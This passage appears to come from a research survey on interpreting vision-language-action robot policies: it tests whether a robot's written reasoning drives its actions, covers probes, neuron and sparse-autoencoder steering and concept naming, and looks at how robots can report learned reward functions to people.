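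To find out why, Karnik and colleagues replaced the arm's text in 100 episodes and let the arm act on the replacement. The last column shows how often the gripper command differed from the original in the parts of an episode where they had edited the text.

| Text | Task success in per cent | Changed gripper commands in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| The arm's own | 86 | 0 |
| Correct text | 89 | 19.1 |
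| Holding and not holding reversed | 87 | 26.7 |
| Wrong object | 87 | 25.8 |
| Actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91 | 18.8 |
| Gibberish | 90 | 22.2 |
| None | 91 | 18.6 |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant. If the arm followed its text, reversing the stated action should have sharply reduced success, but it had no more effect than gibberish did. Replacing the text did change about a fifth of the gripper commands, but the changes had no clear relation to what the words meant. A test like Duan and colleagues' would count these changes as evidence of faithfulness.

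### Architecture, task or measure?

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to corrected text in Karnik and colleagues' tests, but it rarely gave a reason that matched its response to hazards in Foutter and colleagues' edited scenes. Both groups tested the same model, so its architecture can't explain the difference. Karnik and colleagues changed the text and measured the average effect on the driving, whereas Foutter and colleagues changed the image and checked whether the text and the path were both right in each scene. Text can influence a car's speed on average and still be a poor explanation of how the car responds to a particular cyclist. The artificial hazards may also have confused the model, which had never seen generated images in training.

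The contrast between Alpamayo and DeepThinkVLA is harder to interpret because the models differ in architecture, training and task, and nobody has applied the same edits to both on the same task. DeepThinkVLA's developers used reinforcement learning to strengthen the link between its text and its actions, so such training does not guarantee that a model's text drives its actions.

The task probably explains part of the difference. A decision to stop affects a car's whole path over the next few seconds, while an intention to grasp something may affect the gripper only at the end of a long approach. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that text is too coarse for robot control because one written step has to cover many short bursts of movement. They replace the text with lists of numbers that a second copy of the model must also be able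 to use. This raised average success from 58 to 64 per cent on a version of LIBERO with altered scenes and instructions, but a person can't interpret the numbers.

Karnik and colleagues also found that when DeepThinkVLA's text stated an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in only 9.0 per cent of cases. In 76.1 per cent it hardly moved, and in some of those cases the arm may still have been too far from the object to close its gripper. Movements that contradicted the text are harder to explain this way. When the text stated an intention to release, the gripper closed in 23.7 per cent of cases and opened in 8.7 per cent.

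A network also gains little from using its text on narrow tasks, because the image and the instruction almost determine the text, which then adds little information about the demonstrated action. The same is true of instructions that a robot can guess from the scene. This fits Chen and colleagues' results, in which text at run time was unnecessary on LIBERO but useful on the more varied real tasks. DeepThinkVLA was also trained on LIBERO's tasks. Even so, writing down the corn's position may make that position easier for a real network to use.

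Two studies of DeepThinkVLA disagree about whether the object names in its text affect its actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), cited by Karnik and colleagues, corrupted the model's text on LIBERO and found that its actions were sensitive to object names but not to spatial terms or the order of the steps. When Karnik and colleagues changed the text to name the wrong object, success did not fall. Architecture can't explain the disagreement, since both studies tested the same model. However, they altered the text in different ways, and with 100 episodes, Karnik and colleagues could have missed a drop of up to about 5 percentage points. It is therefore still unsettled whether DeepThinkVLA's text names the object that the arm will pick up.

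## Can named concepts be found in a network that was not built from them?

Most robot policies have no concept bottleneck, and the text that some of them write may have little effect on how they move. Researchers can still search a trained network for quantities that match human concepts. Suppose they find one in a robot's activations and call it "laptop near". They could be making any of three claims:

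- Someone who sees only the activations can tell whether a laptop is near.
- Raising or lowering the quantity changes what the robot does.
- The name is right in every situation. The quantity is high whenever a laptop is near and at no other time, and raising it makes the arm behave as if a laptop were there.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because a network can hold information it never uses, and changing its activations can alter the robot's movement in ways unrelated to the named concept.

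### Three ways to read a concept

Training a probe starts with a concept and scenes labelled for whether it applies. Suppose a network has only two activations. In two scenes with a laptop nearby they are (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.6), and in two scenes without one they are (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.7). The rule "near if the first activation is above 0.5" classifies all four scenes correctly. Real networks have thousands of activations, so training a probe means finding a weighted sum of them that separates the labelled scenes.

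Projection onto the vocabulary needs no labelled scenes. VLAs inherit a vocabulary from the language model inside them, and each layer contains neurons that add to the activations passing through:

**output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …**

Here aᵢ is how active neuron i is in the current scene, and wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers. That list is as long as the lists that represent words at the model's output, so a researcher can take its dot product with each of them to find the highest-scoring words. For example, if a neuron's list is (2, 1) and the lists are (1, 0) for "slow", (−1, 0) for "fast" and (0, 1) for "cup", the scores are 2, −2 and 1, so the researcher labels the neuron "slow".

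A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions without labels or words, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Suppose it has learned A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.71, 0.71), and can use only one per activation. It rewrites (3, 0) as 3 × A and (2.1, 2.1) as about 3 × C. Someone then watches recordings of the moments when C was active. If the gripper was just above an object each time, they might name C "about to grasp".

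### What probes can show

Probes can usually decode named concepts from a network that was not built from them. Lu and colleagues used probes to decode object positions and actions from OpenVLA with more than 90 per cent accuracy at most layers, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026).

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained probes on five VLAs to identify which kind of prompt each had received, such as a normal, empty or negated instruction. The probes were right more than 99 per cent of the time. But when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. Jiang and colleagues had found the same gap between what can be decoded from a network and how it behaves.

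Probes can also help control a network. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues combined probes with small linear changes to the activations. According to Grant and colleagues, the method changed how π0.5 grasped and which object it chose.

### Activating neurons by their words

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) assigned words to single neurons in VLAs. They sampled ten neurons from each layer of π0 and of PaliGemma, the VLM it is built on, and looked for neurons with a common pattern in at least 4 of their 30 top-scoring tokens. These patterns were about as common in π0 as in PaliGemma, although π0's robot training had rewarded only actions. One π0 neuron favoured "tough", "strength" and "strong". Another favoured Spanish first names, so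 a readable neuron is not necessarily useful to a robot.

Researchers tested whether the words mattered by holding the activations of a chosen group of neurons at a fixed value, whatever the scene. On ten long LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA's gripper moved 27.7 per cent further on average with "fast" neurons switched on than with "slow" ones, and 148.5 per cent further in the most extreme configuration. All the matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the standardised effect sizes ranged in magnitude from about 0.1 (negligible) to 1.4 (large). The average compares the two groups with each other, so it doesn't show whether the "fast" neurons sped the robot up or the "slow" ones held it back.

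Neurons with "up" words in the second half of the network moved the gripper by 0.086 on average, while those in the first half moved it by only 0.007.

For the physical tests, the team fine-tuned π0-FAST, a relative of π0, on a UR5 arm. Its demonstrations included 75 in which the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket at various heights, and 120 in which it carried a toy seal to a plate at various speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. The researchers then switched on six neurons at a time and ran each condition ten times:

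| Neurons switched on | Result compared with no change |
|---|---|
| "Low" | Lower path |
| "High" | About the same |
| "Slow" (and "safe") | Smaller movements |
| "Fast" (and "risk") | About the same |
| Six at random | About the same |

Adding the words to the instruction had a weaker effect than switching on the neurons. The researchers suggest that the model may already treat its normal path as high and fast. The speed result comes from computed movements, and the arm never slowed down. To compare the conditions fairly, they computed the movement that each would have produced at every step but always carried out the unmodified one.

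Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found that the method did not work reliably for colour, in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They told a π0.5 robot to "approach the chips" and switched on neurons for red or yellow. Over ten trials per condition, the arm did not consistently move towards that colour, and the results overlapped with those for random neurons. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better, presumably because this robot's training tasks, unlike Häon and colleagues', had used those words.

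### General directions and memorised ones

Single neurons often mix several concepts, which is the main reason for using sparse autoencoders. Swann and colleagues trained them on OpenVLA and on two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and the other on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings. Each autoencoder for π0.5's VLM had 2,048 directions, up to 100 of which could be active at once.

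The researchers inspected 120 directions and could interpret 95 of them. But they counted a direction as interpretable if it consistently matched any visible state or event, and that could be a single scene. They therefore also estimated how many directions were general. After labelling 30 by hand, they fitted a formula to four statistics. For LIBERO, it was:

**P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89 × onsets + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × peak − 0.36 × run length)**

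The function σ turns any number into a probability. Onsets are how often the direction switches on in an episode where it is active, and coverage is the share of episodes in which it is ever active. Peak is its highest value in an episode, and run length is the share of the episode for which it stays on each time. With invented values, the formula gives:

| Direction | Onsets | Coverage | Peak | Run length | P(general) |
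|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.84 |
| One particular kitchen | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| "Laptop near", where laptops are rare | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

Applied to every active direction in the layers they examined, the classifiers gave these counts:

| Model and training data | Directions | General | Memorised | Share general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 9,389 | 42 | 9,347 | 0.4% |
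| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 6,987 | 2.6% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 5,930 | 10.8% |

The last row of the invented example shows why the memorised counts are probably too high. A direction that worked for every laptop would still count as memorised if few episodes contained laptops. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that they found such general but rare directions. They conclude that more varied training data produce more general directions. This is plausible, but DROID had its own classifier with different weights, which could explain part of the difference.

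*Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four statistics but divides the general directions into two groups. Reactive directions indicate what is happening now, such as the robot lifting something, while predictive directions provide evidence about what will happen next. A predictive direction would be more useful to someone who wants a warning before the mug passes over the laptop.

### Changing a direction and watching the robot

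Researchers steer a robot with a direction by adding a multiple of it to the network's activations while the robot works. Swann and colleagues found a direction in π0.5 that became active when the gripper was lined up above an object. When they added it in three simulated tasks, the robot moved to the object and hovered there without picking it up. Another direction was active while the robot carried something. When they added that one, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, and in one task it pushed the basket out of the way.

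These effects are clear, but they are selected examples. The researchers report that many directions with a clean, readable pattern had little effect or an unpredictable one.

Jin and colleagues looked for directions that matter by linking them to moments in the task. They reduced each recorded gripper path to the fewest points that stayed close to the original when joined by straight lines. These points tend to fall where the movement changes, such as at a grasp or release. They then grouped similar moments and scored each direction by how sharply its activation rose, fell or spiked around them. A direction that stays equally active before and after a grasp scores zero, however strong its activation is.

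They then set individual high-scoring directions to zero and ran the robot in LIBERO. The figures are success rates in per cent. For the two parts of π0.5, they are ranges over four layers.

| Part of the model | No change | Tied to events | Most active overall | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5, VLM | 96.7 to 96.8 | 94.2 to 96.0 | 94.0 to 96.7 | 95.8 to 96.3 |
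| π0.5, action expert | 96.4 | 0.0 to 15.2 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 73.0 to 95.7 |

In OpenVLA, the directions selected by timing mattered more than the most active ones. In π0.5's VLM, no single direction mattered much. The action expert, the part of π0.5 that generates movements, failed almost completely when the researchers removed any one of its high-scoring directions. It therefore relies heavily on them, but these failures are weak evidence of what any direction represents, because a robot whose arm becomes unstable will fail at every task.

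Gentler changes were more informative. Amplifying one direction in the action expert by half made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and amplifying another raised the lift by 7.2 cm in a different task. Every trial still succeeded. One of the two directions came from the random sample rather than the ranking by events.

An autoencoder can also miss part of what the network uses. OpenVLA's autoencoders reproduced at least 91 per cent of the variation in its activations. But when Jin and colleagues ran the robot on the reproduced activations alone, its success rate fell from 68 per cent to almost nothing at three of four layers, and to 34.8 per cent at the last. So even naming every direction the autoencoders found would have left out something OpenVLA needed. π0.5's success rate barely fell in the same test.

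Concepts may also be spread over several directions. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 autoencoders and searched them for directions linked to 79 concepts of motion, objects and space. Removing a single direction had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of concept-task pairs, depending on the model and layer.

### An object or a place?

A direction that is active whenever a robot picks up the soup could stand for the soup or for the spot where the soup stood in training. Grant and colleagues point out that steering with one direction can't show which, because the soup was always in that spot. They instead replaced the full activations, recording them during one task and inserting them while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. If the activations stood for "pick up the soup", the robot should look for soup in the new scene.

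π0.5 repeated the recorded movement instead. Its actions were closer to those of the old task than to those of the new one in 99.6 per cent of cases, leaving out near ties. The figure was above 96 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA too, but only 57.0 per cent for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1 per cent for SmolVLA.

The researchers tested a physical UR10e arm running π0.5 on two tasks, one with a plush toy and a bowl and the other with blocks. Inserting activations recorded during one task made the arm do that task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, while random changes of the same size did so in 1 of 48 trials. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its place in the recording, the arm with inserted activations went to the old place in all 50 trials. Without them, it went to the object's new place.

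The inserted activations came from the last two layers of the action expert, where one would expect to find a movement rather than a goal. In four of the five models, Grant and colleagues made the robot choose the right goal without an instruction by editing the VLM side at the instruction's position. Random edits did not have this effect. The exception, OpenVLA-OFT, has no separate VLM pathway. It therefore makes sense to look for the choice of object and the arm's movement in different parts of the network.

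### One direction or several?

Ordinary autoencoders give each direction a single strength, which suits a concept that is either present or absent, but many quantities that matter to a robot vary continuously. For example, a network might store the gripper's angle θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), a point on a circle. An autoencoder that uses one direction at a time needs a separate direction for each narrow range of angles. With eight directions, it could still be wrong by up to 22.5 degrees, and a person would have to name all eight to describe a single quantity.

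*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) groups directions into blocks that switch on and off together. In the example, one block of two directions represents every angle exactly. The combined size of its two numbers shows how strongly the block is active, and their proportions give the angle. The researchers trained blocks of three directions, and ordinary autoencoders for comparison, on about 52 million activations from the VLA MolmoAct2.

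A single block predicted quantities such as the gripper's position and task progress better than a single direction did. Some of this advantage is expected, because a block supplies three numbers and a direction supplies only one.

The steering test was more demanding. Two objects lay at opposite ends of a table, and the researchers looked for the smallest set of edits that would redirect the robot's predicted reach from the object named in the instruction to the other one. They then tried those edits on 52 new combinations of scene and instruction, and expressed the effect as a percentage of the effect of replacing the activations outright.

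| Place of the edit | Blocks changed | Effect | Single directions changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The noun in the instruction | 2.2 | 83.8 | 3.5 | 81.9 |
| The image | 20.4 | 84.6 | 36.3 | 97.3 |
| The point where the model reads out the action | 1.0 | 99.7 | 1.0 | 98.2 |

Blocks leave a person with fewer items to inspect. But each block holds three numbers, so the edits to blocks changed more numbers in total, and they had less effect in the image. Editing one direction per concept was enough to redirect the reach at the point where the model reads out the action. The stronger argument for blocks is that they keep a quantity such as position in a single block, so a person can read its value.

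The researchers also used a block that seemed to represent recovery from a failed attempt. They traced it to fewer than 1.4 per cent of the tokens in the fine-tuning data, and when they left those tokens out of training, the robot stopped recovering in that way. This is unusually good support for the block's name, because it connects the block to both the behaviour and the examples that taught it.

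### Is the name right?

Names usually rest on a few strong examples, and the details often suggest a different name. In Häon and colleagues' "low" group, one neuron's top words alternated between "low" and "high", and another's included "medium" and "high". These two neurons may represent level in general. The researchers also warn that a group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron for "up" in one context may behave differently in another.

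Steering can help researchers choose between names for a direction. Swann and colleagues linked one direction to transport because it was active while the robot carried an object. But the direction also grew stronger as the object approached its destination, and adding it sent the robot there without an object, so "close to the destination" fits better than "carrying". They named another direction "pinch grasp", but it was also active, at about half strength, when the robot gripped cans and blocks, so it may measure how far the gripper is open.

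Jin and colleagues had a vision-language model write labels such as "releasing" for groups of moments. They caution that these labels describe the moments, and that the meaning of individual directions remains unclear. In a further test that supports this caution, they suppressed directions that scored highly for an event in one task, both in that task and in a different one. OpenVLA's success fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. Suppressing directions in π0.5's action expert lowered success by 24.0 and 26.9 points. The drops were similar in both tasks, so a name taken from the original task would have been too narrow.

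To support the name "laptop near" across the whole range of situations, researchers would have to settle on it first, then count misses and false alarms in scenes that weren't used to choose it. They would also have to raise and lower the named quantity in those scenes. The steering studies come closest to this, but most cover only a few tasks, and in the physical tests with "low" and "slow", only one end of each scale had an effect.

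### Starting from the user's own terms

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) ask people for the terms first, so they don't have to name directions afterwards. Their system explains the choices of a planner whose internal model people can't read. A user proposes a different plan and asks why the planner didn't choose it. The system answers either that an action in the user's plan would fail because a condition isn't met, or that the plan is worse by the measure the planner minimizes.

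For each term, the user supplies examples of states where it applies and where it doesn't, and the system trains a classifier on them. To explain a failed action, it lists the terms that are false in the state where the action failed. It then samples nearby states in which the same action works, and crosses out every term that is false in any of them. Suppose a player in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, can't push a box:

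| Term that is false when the push fails | Sampled state 1, push works | Sampled state 2, push works | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch is on | True | True | Keep |
| Wall on the left | True | False | Cross out |
| Box beside the target | False | True | Cross out |

The system would answer that the push failed because the switch was off. If the user had never supplied a term for the switch, the search would have crossed out everything, and the empty list would mean that the vocabulary was incomplete. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the system could then highlight the parts of the image that seem to matter, ask the user for a term for them, and test the new term the same way.

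Because classifiers make mistakes, the full version keeps a probability for each term instead of crossing it out at once. When the action works and the term is true, it updates the probability that the term is a real condition:

**new probability = q / (q + p × (1 − q))**

Here q is the old probability and p is how often the term is true in general. If q is 0.5, the probability rises to 0.83 for a term that is true in 20 per cent of states, but only to 0.53 for one that is true in 90 per cent. A term that is nearly always true will usually be true when the action works, whether or not the action needs it.

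The researchers tested the method on Sokoban and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. For Sokoban, 13 people who played the game supplied the terms. The search found the right explanation in every case, although its confidence was only about 0.5 for some very common terms. In a small study with one Sokoban variant, players who received these explanations took 44 seconds on average to finish, compared with 134 seconds for players who saw highlighted images.

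These explanations describe the planner's model of the task, so they are faithful only if the planner uses that model to choose its actions. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation could otherwise lead people to trust the system more than they should. A VLA has no such model to sample from, so someone would have to supply a simulator, and the explanation would describe the simulator's rules, not how the network chooses its actions.

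The system can also fail to signal that a term is missing. If the user has no word for the switch but does have one for a lamp that always lights up with it, no sample will rule out "lamp is on", and the system will give it as the reason. Only a state in which one is on without the other would reveal the mistake.

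## Can a robot tell people what it has learned before deployment, and does it help?

A robot can report features, weights and concept values to the person who will use it. But even an accurate report helps only if that person understands it, notices any mistakes in what the robot learned and can correct them. Bobu and colleagues want people to do this before deployment, because users of something like a self-driving car may not get a second chance after a failure.

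### What a report can contain

Each kind of content exposes some mistakes and hides others. The examples below are for a robot that carries a mug past a laptop.

| Content | Example | Mistake it can expose | Mistake it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features used | "Tilt, laptop proximity" | A missing or irrelevant feature | A wrong weight |
| Weights | "Tilt −1, laptop proximity 0" | A feature that the robot ignores or scores the wrong way round | A feature that doesn't measure what its name suggests |
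| Uncertainty | "Unsure how to treat the laptop" | A gap in the teaching | A confident mistake |
| Labelled examples | A picture of the mug above the keyboard, labelled "laptop proximity: 0" | Faulty code for a feature | A correct feature that the robot doesn't use |
| Sample behaviour | A simulated path over the laptop | Bad behaviour in that scene | Bad behaviour in other scenes, and its cause |

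Robots can also communicate without words. A survey by Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2025) covers visual, haptic and auditory channels. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) uses the robot's questions to communicate. When the robot shows someone several paths and asks which is best, the paths it selected reveal what it has already learned. If every path keeps the mug level but they pass the laptop at different distances, the person can infer that the robot has learned to keep the mug level but is still unsure how far to stay from the laptop.

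Some robots have a policy but no reward function to describe. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that describes such a robot's policy in words and answers questions about it. The questions can be general, such as when the robot slows down, or targeted, such as what it would do with a laptop in its way. Hayes and Shah applied the system to hand-written rules and to policies from reinforcement learning, including deep networks. They intended it partly to help non-experts diagnose faults.

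### A report for a robot that carries coffee

Suppose a robot has learned a weight of −1 for tilt and 0 for laptop proximity. Before its first day at work, it could give its owner this report:

> The task is to carry the mug to the edge of the desk. Tilt has a weight of −1, so paths that keep the mug level score higher. Laptop proximity has a weight of 0, so passing close to the laptop does not affect the score. The sample path goes straight across the desk, with the mug above the keyboard.

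The owner knows that coffee can ruin a laptop, so the third line should stop them. The sample path confirms that the zero matters. In this example the robot can choose between two paths, and the detour tilts the mug slightly more:

| Path | Tilt | Laptop proximity | Score with the learned weights | Score with −1 for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| Around the laptop | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.15 | −0.35 |

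With the learned weights, the robot takes the path over the laptop. If the owner changes the laptop weight to −1, or gives the robot demonstrations that teach it a similar value, it takes the detour.

A small negative weight would be harder to catch. With a laptop weight of −0.05, the path over the keyboard scores −0.14 and the detour scores −0.16, so the robot still carries the coffee over the keyboard. It takes the detour only if the weight is below about −0.08. A report in words could still truthfully state that the robot prefers to stay away from the laptop. Most owners would not do this arithmetic, which is a good reason to include a sample path from a desk where the laptop is in the way.

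The owner may also need to know why the weight is 0. The people who taught the robot may have been careless about the laptop, or the code for laptop proximity may always return 0, in which case changing the weight won't help. A labelled picture of the mug above the keyboard would distinguish these cases.

### Four ways a report could help

A report can help people teach a robot, predict what it will do, decide how far to trust it, or detect that it has learned the wrong objective. Each of these needs its own test:

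| Purpose | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Teaching | How good the robot's reward function is after the person's next lesson |
| Prediction | How often the person correctly anticipates the robot's behaviour in new scenes |
| Trust | Whether the person relies on good robots and refuses to rely on faulty ones |
| Detection | How many planted faults the person finds, and how often they object to a sound robot |

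Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. Someone who reads the coffee report could predict the robot's path over the laptop perfectly but see nothing wrong with it, perhaps because they assume the mug will be empty.

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four tests of how well a person understands a linear reward function. People describe in their own words what the robot considers, pick the relevant features from a list, choose the best of several paths, or demonstrate the path they think the robot would prefer. For the first two tests, the score is the overlap between the person's answer and the truth:

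**score = items in both sets / items in either set**

The items are the features and the comparisons between their weights. Suppose a robot uses tilt and laptop proximity, and gives tilt more weight. That makes two features and one comparison, or three items. A person who names both features in the right order, but adds wall colour as the least important, has given three features and three comparisons, or six items. Three of the six are correct, so the score is 3/6 = 0.5.

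For a demonstrated path, the score is:

**score = 1 − (reward of best path − reward of person's path) / reward of best path**

If the best path earns 10 and the person's path earns 8, the score is 0.8. The formula works only with positive rewards. With negative rewards, like those in the coffee example, a worse path would score above 1, so a researcher would have to shift the rewards first.

Sanneman (2023) found in a later experiment, reported in *Transparent Value Alignment*, that measures like these fall into two groups. One captures whether the person's features and weights match the robot's, and the other captures whether the person and the robot would behave alike. So a person can know the weights without being able to work out the behaviour, as with the laptop weight of −0.05.

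All these tests compare the person's answers with the robot's actual reward function. They measure how well the person understands the robot's objective, so someone can get full marks even if they ought to reject that objective.

### Learning an objective from examples of behaviour

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested whether well-chosen examples help people predict what a simulated self-driving car will do. The car's reward function had five features, including distance from another car, acceleration and turning, and was weighted to make the car fairly bold. It might speed up and merge in front of the other car where a cautious driver would brake and merge behind.

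The method reverses inverse reinforcement learning. Instead of inferring a person's objective, the robot models how a person would infer its own, and picks the scenes that should lead them to the right answer:

**P(weights | examples) ∝ P(weights) × P(example 1 | weights) × P(example 2 | weights) × …**

The result depends on how small a difference the imagined person can notice. Suppose someone is deciding whether the coffee robot takes into account only tilt or also the laptop. The two possible robots would take paths 1 centimetre apart on one desk and 20 centimetres apart on another. A perfect observer could tell them apart on either desk. A more realistic observer might be unable to rule out either possibility unless the paths differ by at least 5 centimetres on average, so the robot would have to show the second desk.

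Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and excluded 30 who failed an attention check. They compared a model of a perfect observer with five models of an imperfect one. After watching the examples, participants saw six new traffic scenes, each with four possible paths, and picked the one they thought fitted the car's style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating counted for them if they were right and against them if not.

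The method designed for a perfect observer showed only one example, because one was enough in theory. The best of the other five methods produced significantly better scores (p = 0.025). This method ruled out an objective only if the resulting path would look clearly different from the one on screen. The researchers picked it as the best after seeing the results, so the comparison probably overstates its advantage. It did not significantly outperform eight randomly chosen scenes, which the researchers showed to another 28 people (p = 0.23).

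The number of examples made almost no difference (r = 0.03), but their variety mattered a lot. People who saw the car merge in front but never behind tended to conclude that it always merged in front. They then did worse on the missing case than people who had seen no merging at all. When the researchers added examples of every strategy to their best method, it beat random scenes, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.049) and not corrected for multiple comparisons. Random examples of every strategy were not significantly better than random scenes (p = 0.159).

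The coffee robot should therefore show a desk it goes straight to and, if there is one, a desk it reaches by a detour. These results concern only prediction, since participants were not asked whether the car was too aggressive. The method also assumes that people already know which features matter.

Explanations of what drives each choice can also improve understanding. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw maps of what the agent attended to, some saw bars that split its expected reward into types, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group. People may need to know both which part of the scene matters and what the agent expects to gain from it.

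### How much detail people can use

A household robot's reward function could have dozens of weights. In the experiments in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), people understood the reward less well and reported more workload as the number of features grew. Giving them the reward directly remained effective throughout, although Sanneman and Shah had expected sample behaviour to work better than a list of features as tasks became more complex. Complete or nearly complete information was associated with a higher workload. Grouping features into broader ones was the next most effective approach, and in the complex settings it was associated with lower workload and better ratings.

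Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generated such groups automatically. Let X be the original features, Y the reward and Z the groups that the person sees. The method looks for the groups that maximise:

**I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)**

I(Y; Z) is the number of bits of information the groups provide about the reward, and I(X; Z) is the number of bits they retain about the features. A larger β favours simpler reports.

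Suppose the mug is equally likely to pass a laptop, a phone, a bowl or a book, and the reward is −1 for the first two and 0 for the others. With β = 0.5, the scores are:

| Groups in the report | Detail retained | Information about the reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, phone, bowl, book | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Electronics, other things | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Objects | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

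"Electronics" and "other things" win because they halve the detail and lose nothing about the reward.

Now suppose the robot has a fault and gives the phone a reward of 0. The method groups objects by the rewards the robot gives them, so the best groups are now the laptop alone and everything else. This grouping scores 0.41, while the old one scores −0.19. An owner who saw the phone listed with the bowl and the book would have a good chance of noticing the mistake. If a designer had fixed the groups in advance, a line such as "avoids electronics" would have hidden it.

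In experiments with a grid to navigate and coloured samples to collect, Sanneman and colleagues found that people had a higher workload when the groups were more detailed. They understood the reward's features less well when the groups predicted the reward less accurately. In the grid task, people also predicted behaviour less well from these less accurate groups. There was no significant link in the colour task, where the pictures of the groups were more complicated, which suggests that a good summary can fail because of how it is displayed.

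### Tracing a failure to one concept

A robot trained only with ceramic and metal mugs may crash into a coffee table when its task involves a glass one, and a person watching may wrongly blame the table. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) helps people find the real cause with counterfactual demonstrations, which show what the robot would have done if one thing had been different.

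The user first demonstrates the right behaviour in the scene where the robot failed. An image editor then changes visual concepts in that scene, such as an object's colour or material, and the system runs the unchanged policy on each edited version. It looks for the smallest number of edits after which, at every time step t:

**|action in edited scene − person's action| < ε**

If changing the mug from glass to ceramic turns a failed run into a successful one, the system shows the user both runs side by side and asks whether the material should matter. If the user answers no, the system copies their demonstration into scenes with mugs of every material available to it and fine-tunes the policy on the copies, so one demonstration can teach the robot about many kinds of mug.

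The user has to answer this question because the answer depends on what they want. Someone who asked for a mug may consider the glass object a cup, in which case the material matters and the robot should leave the object alone.

Peng and colleagues tested the method with real users on two navigation tasks and on VIMA, the simulated tabletop. Counterfactual demonstrations made people significantly more accurate at identifying irrelevant concepts. The feedback also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for fine-tuning and the effort required from users.

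A counterfactual comes from running the policy itself, whereas a robot's written reasoning may have no effect on its arm. If the edit changes only the material, the change in behaviour must be due to the material. However, the system is limited to the concepts on its list, and it starts with a failure that the user has already noticed. To use it before deployment, someone would have to run the robot in scenes likely to make it fail.

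*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large study of people working with computer agents, also found benefits from counterfactual explanations. It compared them with decision trees, natural-language explanations, similar past cases and no explanation, among other conditions. Confidence scores did poorly, so a robot that reports being "80 per cent sure" may not help people much.

### Naming what the demonstrations left unclear

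Demonstrations often leave it unclear whether someone doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on keeping the mug level. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, have the robot find such gaps, name them and ask for further demonstrations. Their model of the person extends maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning by giving each feature its own attention level β:

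**P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)**

As before, θ is the weight of feature φ, and β is the attention paid to it. The predicted paths are the same whether the feature is a minor concern that gets full attention (β = 1, θ = −0.1) or a major concern that gets slight attention (β = 0.1, θ = −1). More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish these two cases.

The robot looks for gaps by measuring how much each feature varies. If people kept the mug level every time but passed the laptop at all sorts of distances, they probably weren't attending to the laptop. Because some features naturally vary more than others, the researchers first simulated people who did and did not attend to each one. The robot then compares every possible set of neglected features. With invented figures, suppose the observed variation has these probabilities:

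| Feature | If the person attended to it | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Laptop distance | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The probability of the data is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 if the person neglected only the laptop, 0.05 if they neglected both features, 0.03 if they neglected neither and 0.005 if they neglected only tilt. If all four explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person neglected only the laptop is now 0.30 / 0.385 = 0.78.

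The robot puts the result into a sentence template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". It then asks for demonstrations that focus on this feature. When it learns from them, it assumes high attention to the laptop and low attention to everything else. It assumes the reverse for the original demonstrations.

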